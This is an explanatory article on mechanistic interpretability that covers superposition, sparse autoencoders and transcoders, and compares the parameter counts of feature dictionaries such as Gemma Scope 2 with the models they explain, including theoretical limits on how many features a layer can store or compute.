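# Feature dictionaries larger than the neural network they explain

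## What are features, superposition and feature dictionaries?

A feature dictionary is a list of properties that researchers believe a neural network represents, each paired with the pattern of internal numbers that stands for it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their answers, build these dictionaries because looking at individual neurons is often a poor way to explain a network. The dictionaries tend to be very large, often larger than the part of the network they describe.

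### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own stored numbers, adds up the products and passes on the result. Training sets the stored numbers, called weights or parameters, and they stay fixed afterwards. The numbers that flow through the layers are called activations, and they depend on the input.

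Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model keeps a running activation called the residual stream, which starts as a list of numbers representing the token. Each layer reads the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting list and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately.

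Suppose the stream has only two numbers, currently (1, 2), and the next MLP layer has three neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of these numbers, and a function called ReLU replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each activation by that neuron's output weights and adds the results to the stream.

| Neuron | Input weights | Weighted sum | Activation after ReLU | Output weights |
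|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (0.5, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (2, −0.5) | 1 | 1 | (−0.5, 1) |

The layer's output is 3 × (0.5, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, 1) = (1, 1), so the stream becomes (2, 3). The layer has twelve weights, six for reading and six for writing.

Real streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions (one per number in the list), but that is too few to keep every neuron's output separate. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a fifty-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

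### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One way to explain such a network is to look at which inputs activate each neuron. This works well for some neurons, such as those in image models that respond to curves and little else. Other neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, so you learn rather little from knowing that one of them is active. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The researchers also found a neuron in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

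The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues set it out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and tested it on very small networks. In this hypothesis, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". The network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. When a feature is present, the activation moves along that direction, and it moves further if the feature is stronger. When several features are present, their movements add up.

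If all the directions had to be exactly perpendicular, a layer with 1,000 dimensions could hold at most 1,000 features. Far more directions are available if they only need to be nearly perpendicular, though how many of them a network can use is a separate question. A network can therefore represent more features than it has dimensions, with some interference between them. This interference is tolerable because features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from most inputs, so they seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues use themselves as an example of this sparsity. Language models contain information about some of them, but their names presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

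### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough to work by hand has three features and two dimensions. Put the three directions 120 degrees apart, pointing at the corners of an equilateral triangle:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

("Nearly perpendicular" is generous for directions this far apart. Two dimensions leave little room, and the interference is correspondingly bad.) The toy network squeezes the three feature strengths $x$ into two numbers $h$ and then tries to get them back:

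$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the three directions. The bias $b$ is a learned constant, which can stay at zero here.

If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then $h$ is (1, 0). Multiplying by $W^T$ takes the dot product of $h$ with each feature's direction and gives (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two negative entries are interference. The ReLU sets them to zero, leaving (1, 0, 0), which matches the original input exactly. By symmetry, recovery is also exact when either of the other features is active alone.

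When features 1 and 2 are both on at full strength, their directions add up to $h$ = (0.5, 0.87). The comparison gives (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the network recovers the right two features at half their true strength. If feature 2 were on at only 0.5, the output would be (0.75, 0, 0), and feature 2 would be lost. If all three features are on at full strength, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

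Whether the triangle is better than leaving out a feature depends on how often features appear together. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and leave out feature 3. Suppose each feature appears at strength 1 with probability $p$, independently of the others, and we score both schemes by their average squared error with no bias. The triangle's error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$, and the alternative's is $p$. When each feature appears 1% of the time, the triangle is much better, with an error of about 0.00015 compared with 0.01. When each appears half the time, the triangle's error is about 0.56 and the alternative's is 0.5, so leaving out feature 3 is better.

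Training finds the same solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important and ignored the other three. When the five were equally important and each was active only 5% of the time, it represented all of them, arranged as a regular pentagon. The switches between arrangements were abrupt, somewhat like phase changes in physics. Without the ReLU, the same network never represents more features than it has dimensions.

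### The larger network behind the small one

The 2022 paper also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition, as well as store them and read them back. The task was to compute each feature's absolute value. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the direct method needs two neurons per feature, so forty neurons are enough for only twenty features. The experiment used forty neurons and a hundred features. Once the features were sparse enough, the trained network shared neurons between them and computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons, with some error.

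Elhage and colleagues inferred from this that the networks people train may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", a view that much later work has adopted. In the imagined larger network, each feature has its own neuron, only a few neurons are active at once, and features don't interfere with each other. The real network approximates this with fewer neurons and more noise. This view fits their working definition of a feature, which is roughly a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to.

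If that is right, explaining a network means finding all its feature directions and using them to "unfold" its activations into those of the larger network. The unfolded version has more neurons than the original by construction, which is why one would expect the explanation to be larger than the model. With a complete list of features, researchers could at least begin to argue that a model contains no mechanism of some dangerous kind.

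How well superposition describes real language models is still an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. The average prediction error (measured as cross-entropy) is about 0.82 if the neuron fires for only one feature, and 0.69 if it fires for two. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though one neuron has no room for superposition.

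Neurons may also be easier to interpret than their reputation suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) confirms that neurons in a Gemma 3 model are polysemantic across their full range of activation, but finds that their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as the entries of a learned dictionary. Similarly, many neurons in the absolute-value experiment had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for others. Mixed neurons are well established, and the hidden larger network is one good explanation for them.

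### How researchers build a dictionary

To unfold an activation, one has to recover many feature strengths from a shorter list of numbers. In general that is impossible, because there are more unknowns than equations. It becomes possible when nearly all the unknowns are zero, and the usual tool that exploits this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, define it with an encoder and a decoder:

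$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here $x$ is an activation with $n$ numbers and $f(x)$ is a much longer list of $M$ strengths. The function $\sigma$ sets the weak ones to zero. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the $M$ directions that make up the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

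The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second adds $\lambda$ for each nonzero strength, which pushes the autoencoder to use few dictionary entries at a time. Earlier versions, including the one in *Towards Monosemanticity*, penalised the sum of the strengths instead, which is easier to train on. McDougall and colleagues call the dictionary entries latents and keep the word "feature" for whatever the language model itself represents. The distinction matters because this loss does not guarantee that the two match.

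A dictionary's L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have target L0 values between 10 and 150, a tiny fraction of the latents available.

An SAE describes what an activation contains. It gives no direct account of how an MLP layer turned one activation into the next. For that, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders, which have the same two-part form but a different target:

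$$\hat{y} = W_{dec}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}) + b_{dec}, \qquad L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The transcoder is trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input $x$, again using only a few latents at a time. Here $z$ is the list of latent strengths, and the last term penalizes their sum. One latent in a transcoder for the small language model GPT-2 responded most to tokens such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", the endings of Polish and other European surnames. In a blind comparison on another model, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder latents, compared with 38 of 50 from an SAE. The gap is too small to rank the methods, but it suggests that training latents to imitate the layer doesn't make them much harder to interpret.

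A cross-layer transcoder extends the idea to the whole depth of a model. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

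JumpReLU is a ReLU with a threshold, $a^{\ell}$ holds the latent strengths at layer $\ell$, and the sum adds the contributions from that layer and all earlier ones. Training minimises the imitation error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. When the largest dictionary replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest predictions. Each pair of connected layers needs its own decoder, so the parameter count grows with the square of the depth.

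With all these tools, researchers choose the number of latents, and their choice affects which latents they find. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same one-layer model. With 512 latents, one was specific to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, three were specific to base64. One fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the third on base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, there were many more. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that splitting would end at some idealised set of features and that smaller dictionaries give a kind of summary of that set. If so, a researcher may be able to use a smaller dictionary without getting anything badly wrong. But if latents keep splitting as the dictionary grows, the researcher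 cannot tell from the dictionary how many features the full set should contain.

The length matters because every latent adds its own weights. A transcoder with eight latents for the three-neuron layer in the table above would need 32 weights and ten biases, or 42 numbers, compared with twelve in the layer itself. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that full-scale dictionaries also typically have more parameters at a given layer than the model does. People generally expect an explanation to be simpler than the thing it explains. A dictionary's explanation of a single token may be simpler, since only a few latents are on, but the whole dictionary can contain more numbers than the layer.

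## How much larger than the model are the dictionaries?

Each latent in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary adds two lists of numbers, a row of the encoder and a column of the decoder. On a residual stream of width $d$ each list has $d$ numbers, so a dictionary of $m$ latents has about $2md$ parameters. (Biases and thresholds add roughly two more numbers per latent, too few to matter.)

### When a dictionary outgrows its layer

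In a standard transformer layer, attention uses four matrices of size $d \times d$, or $4d^2$ weights. The MLP has $4d$ neurons, each with $d$ input weights and $d$ output weights, which makes another $8d^2$. The dictionary is therefore larger than the layer when

$$2md > 12d^2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad m > 6d.$$

Six latents per dimension is not many for a method whose purpose is to list far more features than there are dimensions.

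Gemma 3 1B, the second-smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, departs a little from the standard design. Its residual stream has 1,152 dimensions, and each MLP has 6,912 neurons. Each neuron has one set of output weights and two sets of input weights, one of which controls how much of the other's result gets through. The MLP therefore has 3 × 1,152 × 6,912 weights, or 23.9 million. Attention adds only 2.9 million, because the attention heads share some of their matrices. The layer has 26.8 million weights in total, about $20d^2$, so a dictionary with more than 11,648 latents is larger than the layer. The smallest dictionaries that Google published for this model have 16,384 latents.

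The largest have many more. For four of the model's 26 layers, Gemma Scope 2 includes a dictionary of the residual stream labelled "1m". These labels round off powers of two: Neuronpedia, a website for browsing learned dictionaries, gives the exact size of a "1m" dictionary from Google's previous suite as 1,048,576 latents, which is $2^{20}$. The count for Gemma 3 1B is then

$$2 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \times 1{,}152 = 2{,}415{,}919{,}104.$$

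Gemma 3 1B has about 1.0 billion parameters, with 698 million in its layers and 302 million in the table that turns tokens into starting activations. A dictionary for one point in the model has 2.4 times as many parameters as the whole model and 90 times as many as the layer it is attached to.

The factor of 90 is a somewhat unfair comparison, because the residual stream also carries the output of earlier layers. One of the four dictionaries sits after layer 13 (counting from zero), where the stream carries the output of the token table and fourteen layers. The dictionary is still 3.6 times larger than their combined 678 million weights.

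The instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, one part of the suite, recommend smaller widths of 64k or 256k for most purposes. At 256k, a dictionary for Gemma 3 1B has 604 million parameters, about 60% as many as the whole model and 22 times as many as the layer. McDougall and colleagues found that wider dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, with little effect on how interpretable the latents are, which is a reason to use them despite their size.

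### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A transcoder has the same two lists per latent, but it stands in for an MLP, so their sizes can be compared more directly. A standard MLP with $n$ neurons has $2nd$ weights and a transcoder with $m$ latents has $2md$, so the transcoder is larger if it has more latents than the MLP has neurons. Gemma's MLPs have three lists of weights per neuron, which raises the threshold to one and a half times as many latents as neurons, or 10,368 latents for the 1B model. A 16k transcoder for that model has 37.7 million weights, compared with 23.9 million in the MLP. Many of Google's transcoders also have a skip connection, a single $d \times d$ matrix that handles the linear part of the layer's work and adds only 1.3 million weights in the 1B model.

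Cross-layer transcoders grow much faster, because each latent needs a separate decoder list for every layer it writes to. With $F$ latents at each of $L$ layers, and one encoder list per latent, the total is

$$Fd\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right) = Fd\,\frac{L(L+3)}{2}.$$

In a cross-layer transcoder for a 26-layer model, the average latent has 14.5 lists of weights, compared with two in an ordinary transcoder. With the same number of latents, a cross-layer transcoder is 7.25 times as large as a set of ordinary ones. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, and had to split the decoder weights across many devices to do so. When they traced which latents contributed to a prediction on a test prompt, fewer latents accounted for a given share of the influence in the cross-layer version.

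Google lists these cross-layer transcoders with widths of 256k and 512k but does not specify in its paper whether these widths count latents per layer or in total. For Gemma 3 1B, the 256k version has about 4.4 billion parameters if the width is a total and about 114 billion if it is per layer.

The 512k is more likely the total across all layers than the number at each layer. McDougall and colleagues started each cross-layer transcoder from latents they had already trained in single-layer dictionaries. The widest transcoders in the suite have 262,144 latents, so they could not have supplied 512k at every layer. Other published cross-layer transcoders are also named for their totals. The documentation of the circuit-tracer software, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists two for Gemma 2 2B, an earlier model that also has 26 layers. The name "426K"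 matches 16,384 latents per layer. The other is named "2.5M", and Neuronpedia shows a cross-layer transcoder for the same model with 98k latents at a single layer, which gives about 2.5 million over 26 layers. These comparisons don't prove what Google's label means, but 4.4 billion is the safer figure to use.

### What the trillion parameters of Gemma Scope 2 include

McDougall and colleagues said in December 2025 that they had trained over 1 trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2. The five Gemma 3 models it covers, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, have about 44 billion in total. The first total is about 23 times the second, but this does not necessarily mean that an explanation of a model is 23 times as large as the model.

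The suite's total parameter count overstates the size of any one explanation, mainly because the suite holds many alternative explanations of the same activations. For the residual stream after layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, it has twelve dictionaries, one for each combination of four widths and three sparsity levels. Together they have 9.6 billion parameters, but a researcher would normally pick one. Some combinations also have repeat runs from different random starting points, which let researchers check whether training finds the same latents twice. Each dictionary has a further version tuned for the chat model. The suite also covers attention outputs and MLP outputs separately, although the residual stream already contains both.

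The announced total of a trillion parameters is also a very loose lower bound. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, so a 262k dictionary for one layer has 2.8 billion parameters. Google lists two such dictionaries, at different sparsities, for the residual stream at every layer, and two more for the MLP output. Including the chat-tuned versions, these dictionaries alone have about 1.4 trillion parameters. The announced total is therefore an unreliable numerator for any ratio, as well as a misleading one.

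The previous suite, released in 2024 for the Gemma 2 models, covered the largest model less fully. Google's *gemma scope* page lists dictionaries for only three of that model's layers, all of one width. Wider dictionaries need more training data as well as more memory. The widest in that release, with $2^{20}$ latents, each used 16 billion tokens of training text, compared with 4 billion for the narrowest.

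It is better to compare the model with one complete set of transcoders, one per MLP. The table gives the sizes of such sets, excluding biases and skip connections, and assumes the more likely reading of the cross-layer width.

| Set covering every MLP | Parameters in the set | Compared with the MLPs | Compared with the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 16k transcoders | 0.98 billion | 1.6× | 1.0× |
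| Gemma 3 1B, 262k transcoders | 15.7 billion | 25× | 16× |
| Gemma 3 1B, 262k cross-layer transcoder | 4.4 billion | 7.1× | 4.4× |
| Gemma 3 27B, 16k transcoders | 10.9 billion | 0.5× | 0.4× |
| Gemma 3 27B, 262k transcoders | 175 billion | 8.1× | 6.5× |

The smallest complete set of dictionaries for the 1B model is about as large as the model itself, but it leaves out attention. Adding a 16k sparse autoencoder for each layer's attention output brings the set to 1.85 billion parameters, 2.7 times the number of weights in the 26 layers. The larger set still doesn't explain how the attention heads select which tokens to draw information from.

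For the 27B model, the smallest set is only half the size of the MLPs it imitates, so dictionaries are not necessarily larger than their models. Researchers choose the dictionary's width, and the same width is a smaller multiple of a wider residual stream. A 16k dictionary has fourteen latents per dimension in the 1B model and three in the 27B model. But a larger model presumably represents more features, so the dictionary probably leaves more of them out. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the developers' post about the release, suggests the 16k width for tracing circuits because tracing takes a lot of computation in large models. This reason does not address whether 16,384 latents are enough.

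### Very large dictionaries that are still incomplete

The best evidence that large dictionaries are incomplete comes from two 2024 studies of models that were then among the strongest available.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic has not published the width of that stream. If the width were 8,192, which is only a guess, the largest dictionary would have about 550 billion parameters, nearly 700 times as many as a standard layer of that width. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents never became active on a large sample of text, so the number of usable latents was closer to 12 million.

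The model knew about many things that the dictionary did not cover. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Rare topics were the ones most likely to be missing. As a rough rule, a topic had an even chance of its own latent if it appeared about once in as many tokens as the dictionary had working latents. On that rule, a dictionary of a million latents would tend to miss anything rarer than one token in a million, and finding a topic that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion latents. For a stream as narrow as Gemma 3 1B's, that would mean 2.3 trillion parameters at one layer. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding every feature at every layer would take more computing power than training the model had.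 (Whether all those added latents would belong to the network is another matter.)

In the same year, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They also proposed a useful way to express how much a dictionary misses. It works as follows:

1. Replace the activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, and let the rest of the model run as usual.
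2. Measure the loss, meaning how badly the model now predicts the next token.
3. Use a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates loss to training compute, to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach that loss.
4. Divide by the compute that went into the original model.

With the reconstruction in place of its original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

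This measure is much harsher than the raw change in loss, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute. A 12% rise in loss is then equivalent to keeping only 10% of the compute, since $10^{0.05}$ is about 1.12. Even a 1% rise is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The same dictionary may therefore seem to capture nearly everything when judged by loss and almost nothing when judged by compute. The compute figure is more informative for explaining what makes a strong model better than a weak one, because most of the compute goes into the last small improvements in loss.

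It still covers only one layer of GPT-4. Replacing activations at many layers lets errors build up, as in the 18-layer model with the cross-layer transcoder. We also can't tell from a low score whether more latents would help, or whether some of what the model represents cannot take the form of a sparse list at all. But a low score does mean that these dictionaries were incomplete despite being very large, so their size is not simply what a complete explanation requires.

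### What laboratories do now

Since then, the two laboratories that have done most to build these dictionaries have turned away from the goal of a complete one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety. Less than three weeks later, the team released Gemma Scope 2. It wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it hoped the suite would be useful to others. Google described the suite as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to date, and its current documentation, *Gemma Scope*, still points users to it.

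Anthropic made a similar change during 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. This is partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes looking inside them more urgent. An investigator can explain a particular incident with an incomplete dictionary, as long as it contains the latents that matter for that incident.

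Anthropic's researchers still use dictionaries in this way. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour, but notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations to read. To reduce this number, the researchers tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation and training the dictionary on those averages. A turn of 500 tokens, with 50 latents active on each, then gives 50 activations to read instead of 25,000. A judge model preferred the averaged latents as a description of the turn 77% of the time, though they were worse for telling one turn from another (74% accuracy compared with 95%). Averaging reduces what a person has to read about a given text without requiring a smaller dictionary.

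Other recent work uses no dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study, so together they have roughly twice as many parameters as that model. This ratio is lower than the running example's 2.4, but every explanation comes from a network that is itself hard to explain.

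The smallest option is to use the model's own neurons, which adds no parameters. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and need not train a second, unfolded model. His colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested part of this on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*). When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, the loss rose by 2.9%. Under the illustrative scaling law above, that would be like keeping a little over half of the training compute. This result is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 10%, since the models differ and leaving a neuron switched on is not the same as explaining it.

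*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that individual neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

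## How many features can a network store, and how many can it compute?

Larger dictionaries keep yielding more latents, and nobody has yet found where this stops. Theory can put an upper limit on the number of features, which depends on whether a network only has to store them or also has to compute new ones from them. The number of features a layer of $n$ neurons can store grows exponentially with $n$, but the number it can compute grows only as about $n^2$, as does its number of weights.

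### Why so many directions fit

The easiest way to find nearly perpendicular directions is to choose them at random. Give each direction $n$ coordinates and toss a coin to make each one $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$, so that the direction has length 1. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of $n$ terms, each $+1/n$ or $-1/n$ with equal probability. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Much larger overlaps are very rare. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

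$$P(|d_i \cdot d_j| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}.$$

A set of $N$ directions contains fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is below $N^2 e^{-\varepsilon^2 n/2}$. If that number is at most 1, some choice of directions must have no such pairs at all. A suitable set therefore exists for any $N$ up to

$$N = e^{\varepsilon^2 n/4}.$$

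Doubling the number of neurons squares the number of directions. The same conclusion follows from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984), by which any $N$ points fit into a space of about $\log N/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions with little change to the distances between them.

The growth is exponential but starts slowly. In the 1,152 dimensions of Gemma 3 1B's residual stream, the formula guarantees only 17 directions if overlaps must stay below 0.1, which is useless because 1,152 exactly perpendicular directions exist. The guarantee rises to about 100,000 directions if the limit is 0.2, and to about 180 billion if it is 0.3.

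### Why reading them back needs sparsity

As in the three-feature example, the dot product with a feature's direction is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't, plus interference from the other active features. When $k$ features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with that direction have random signs, so the interference adds up to about $\sqrt{k/n}$.

Suppose Gemma 3 1B stored a million features in random directions, and a reading above 0.5 counted as "present". With 10 features active, the interference is about 0.09, and an absent feature looks present roughly once in 25 inputs. With the same directions but 100 features active, the interference rises to about 0.29, and some 45,000 absent features look present on every input.

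One can turn this around and ask how wide the layer has to be. The largest of $m$ random interference terms is about $\sqrt{2\ln m}$ times the typical one. Keeping it below 0.5 requires

$$n > 8k\ln m,$$

which is about 1,100 dimensions for 10 active features out of a million. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a bound of this form, proportional to $k \log m$, for any given set of active features.

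A guarantee that covers every possible combination at once requires many more dimensions. Among so many combinations, some will have all $k$ overlaps pushing the same way, so each overlap must stay below $1/(2k)$. Putting that into the formula for $N$ gives a width of $16k^2\ln m$, or about 22,000 dimensions in the same example. Vompa argues that networks typically operate in the regime that needs fewer dimensions, since they only need to read the inputs they actually get.

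Cleverer decoders, such as sparse optimisation, can do better. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that sparse optimisation can recover every combination with a width proportional to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. But it does this by searching for a short list of features that fits the whole activation, whereas a layer of a network has only a linear map and a simple nonlinearity. Linear reading is still enough for exponential capacity if few features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats representing features and reading them linearly as separate problems, and finds that an exponential number of features is possible in both.

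### Computing ANDs with shared neurons

Most work on computation in superposition uses a very simple kind of new feature. The AND of two features is present only when both of them are. A language model might combine "this text is in French" with "this text is about cooking" to predict the name of a dish. One neuron can do it:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

This gives 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise.

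If every AND has its own neuron, reading the inputs from superposition isn't the hard part. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out how wide the stored activation must be in this case. When the number of active features is small enough, the answer is between 2 and 16 times $k \log m$, depending on what counts as success:

| Standard for success | Threshold fixed halfway | Threshold tuned |
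|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | $16\,k\log m$ | $4\,k\log m$ |
| The probability that every output is right goes to one | $8\,k\log m$ | $2\,k\log m$ |

The two standards differ because ANDs share inputs. One badly misread feature can make every AND that uses it wrong, so a rare misreading may produce thousands of errors. Such misreadings raise the expected number of errors a lot but barely change the probability of having none.

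This scheme needs a neuron for every pair of features, so a thousand features require 499,500 neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how the pairs can share neurons instead. Its three-step construction makes the AND of every pair of $m$ features readable from one layer, provided only a few features are active at a time.

1. Connect each neuron to a random selection of the features, with a weight of 1. Every feature has the same small probability $p$ of being in the selection.
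2. Give each neuron a bias of −1, so that it activates only if at least two of its features are present.
3. To read the AND of two features, average the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

With 10,000 neurons and $p = 0.05$, about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons connect to any given pair of features. If both features are present, all 25 neurons have an activation of at least 1, so their average is also at least 1. If only one is present, along with three unrelated features, each unrelated feature connects to about 5% of the 25 neurons and activates them by mistake, so the average is about 0.15 when it should be 0. A threshold of 0.5 nearly always gives the right answer. The 10,000 neurons can therefore replace the 499,500 that the direct method would need, with an occasional error.

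In the formal version, the necessary width grows only as a power of $\log m$, divided by the square of the permitted error. If the input features are themselves in superposition, it grows as about $\sqrt{m}$. These results describe what happens as $m$ becomes very large, so they don't help much with choosing an actual size. Shi and colleagues point out that the logarithmic factor for inputs outside superposition, $\log_2^8 m$, is about 25 billion for a million features. The direct method would need 500 billion neurons, at most twenty times as many. Limiting the error to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 100, and then the direct method needs fewer neurons. The construction may well do better in practice than its proof guarantees, as the small example suggests.

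The $\sqrt{m}$ result seems suspicious because it implies that a layer can compute more ANDs than it has weights. If $\sqrt{m}$ neurons can compute the AND of every pair of $m$ features, then $n$ neurons can compute on the order of $n^4$ ANDs, but a layer of $n$ neurons with $n$ inputs has only $n^2$ weights.

The explanation is that "all pairs" is one fixed task. The layer's weights don't have to depend on which ANDs matter, and they can be almost anything. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also makes every AND readable. A particular AND is singled out by the readout, the choice of which neurons to average, which isn't part of the layer. A later layer that uses that AND must have the readout in its own weights. So a researcher who reads an AND from a model's activations has not shown that the model uses it, because an untrained model might have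 passed the same test.

### Why the number of weights sets the limit

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that receive $m$ features and must output $m'$ particular ANDs in a particular order. The same architecture must be able to produce any other list of $m'$ ANDs when given different weights, and the limit comes from counting the possible lists.

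1. There are $P = m(m-1)/2$ pairs to choose from.
2. The number of ordered lists of $m'$ different pairs is $P(P-1)(P-2)\cdots(P-m'+1)$. This is at least $m'!$, because $P$ is at least $m'$.
3. Any two different lists disagree on some input. If two networks have the same architecture and the same weights, they give the same outputs, so each list needs its own setting of the weights.
4. Weights that take up $B$ bits have $2^B$ possible settings. Therefore $2^B \ge m'!$, and $B$ must be at least $\log_2(m'!)$, which grows as $m' \log m'$.
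5. A network with a constant number of $n \times n$ layers and a constant number of bits per weight has on the order of $n^2$ bits. So $n^2$ must be at least on the order of $m'\log m'$.

Solving for $m'$ shows that $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ features. The argument applies to any activation function, and even to systems that aren't neural networks, as long as the parameters alone determine which list they compute.

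In the running example, one MLP in Gemma 3 1B has 23.9 million weights. If each could hold 16 useful bits, the layer could hold 382 million bits. Specifying a pair from a million features takes about 39 bits, so the layer could compute at most 9.8 million freely chosen ANDs, or about 1,400 per neuron and 0.4 per weight. A dictionary with a million latents is well within this limit, so counting alone can't show that it lists too many.

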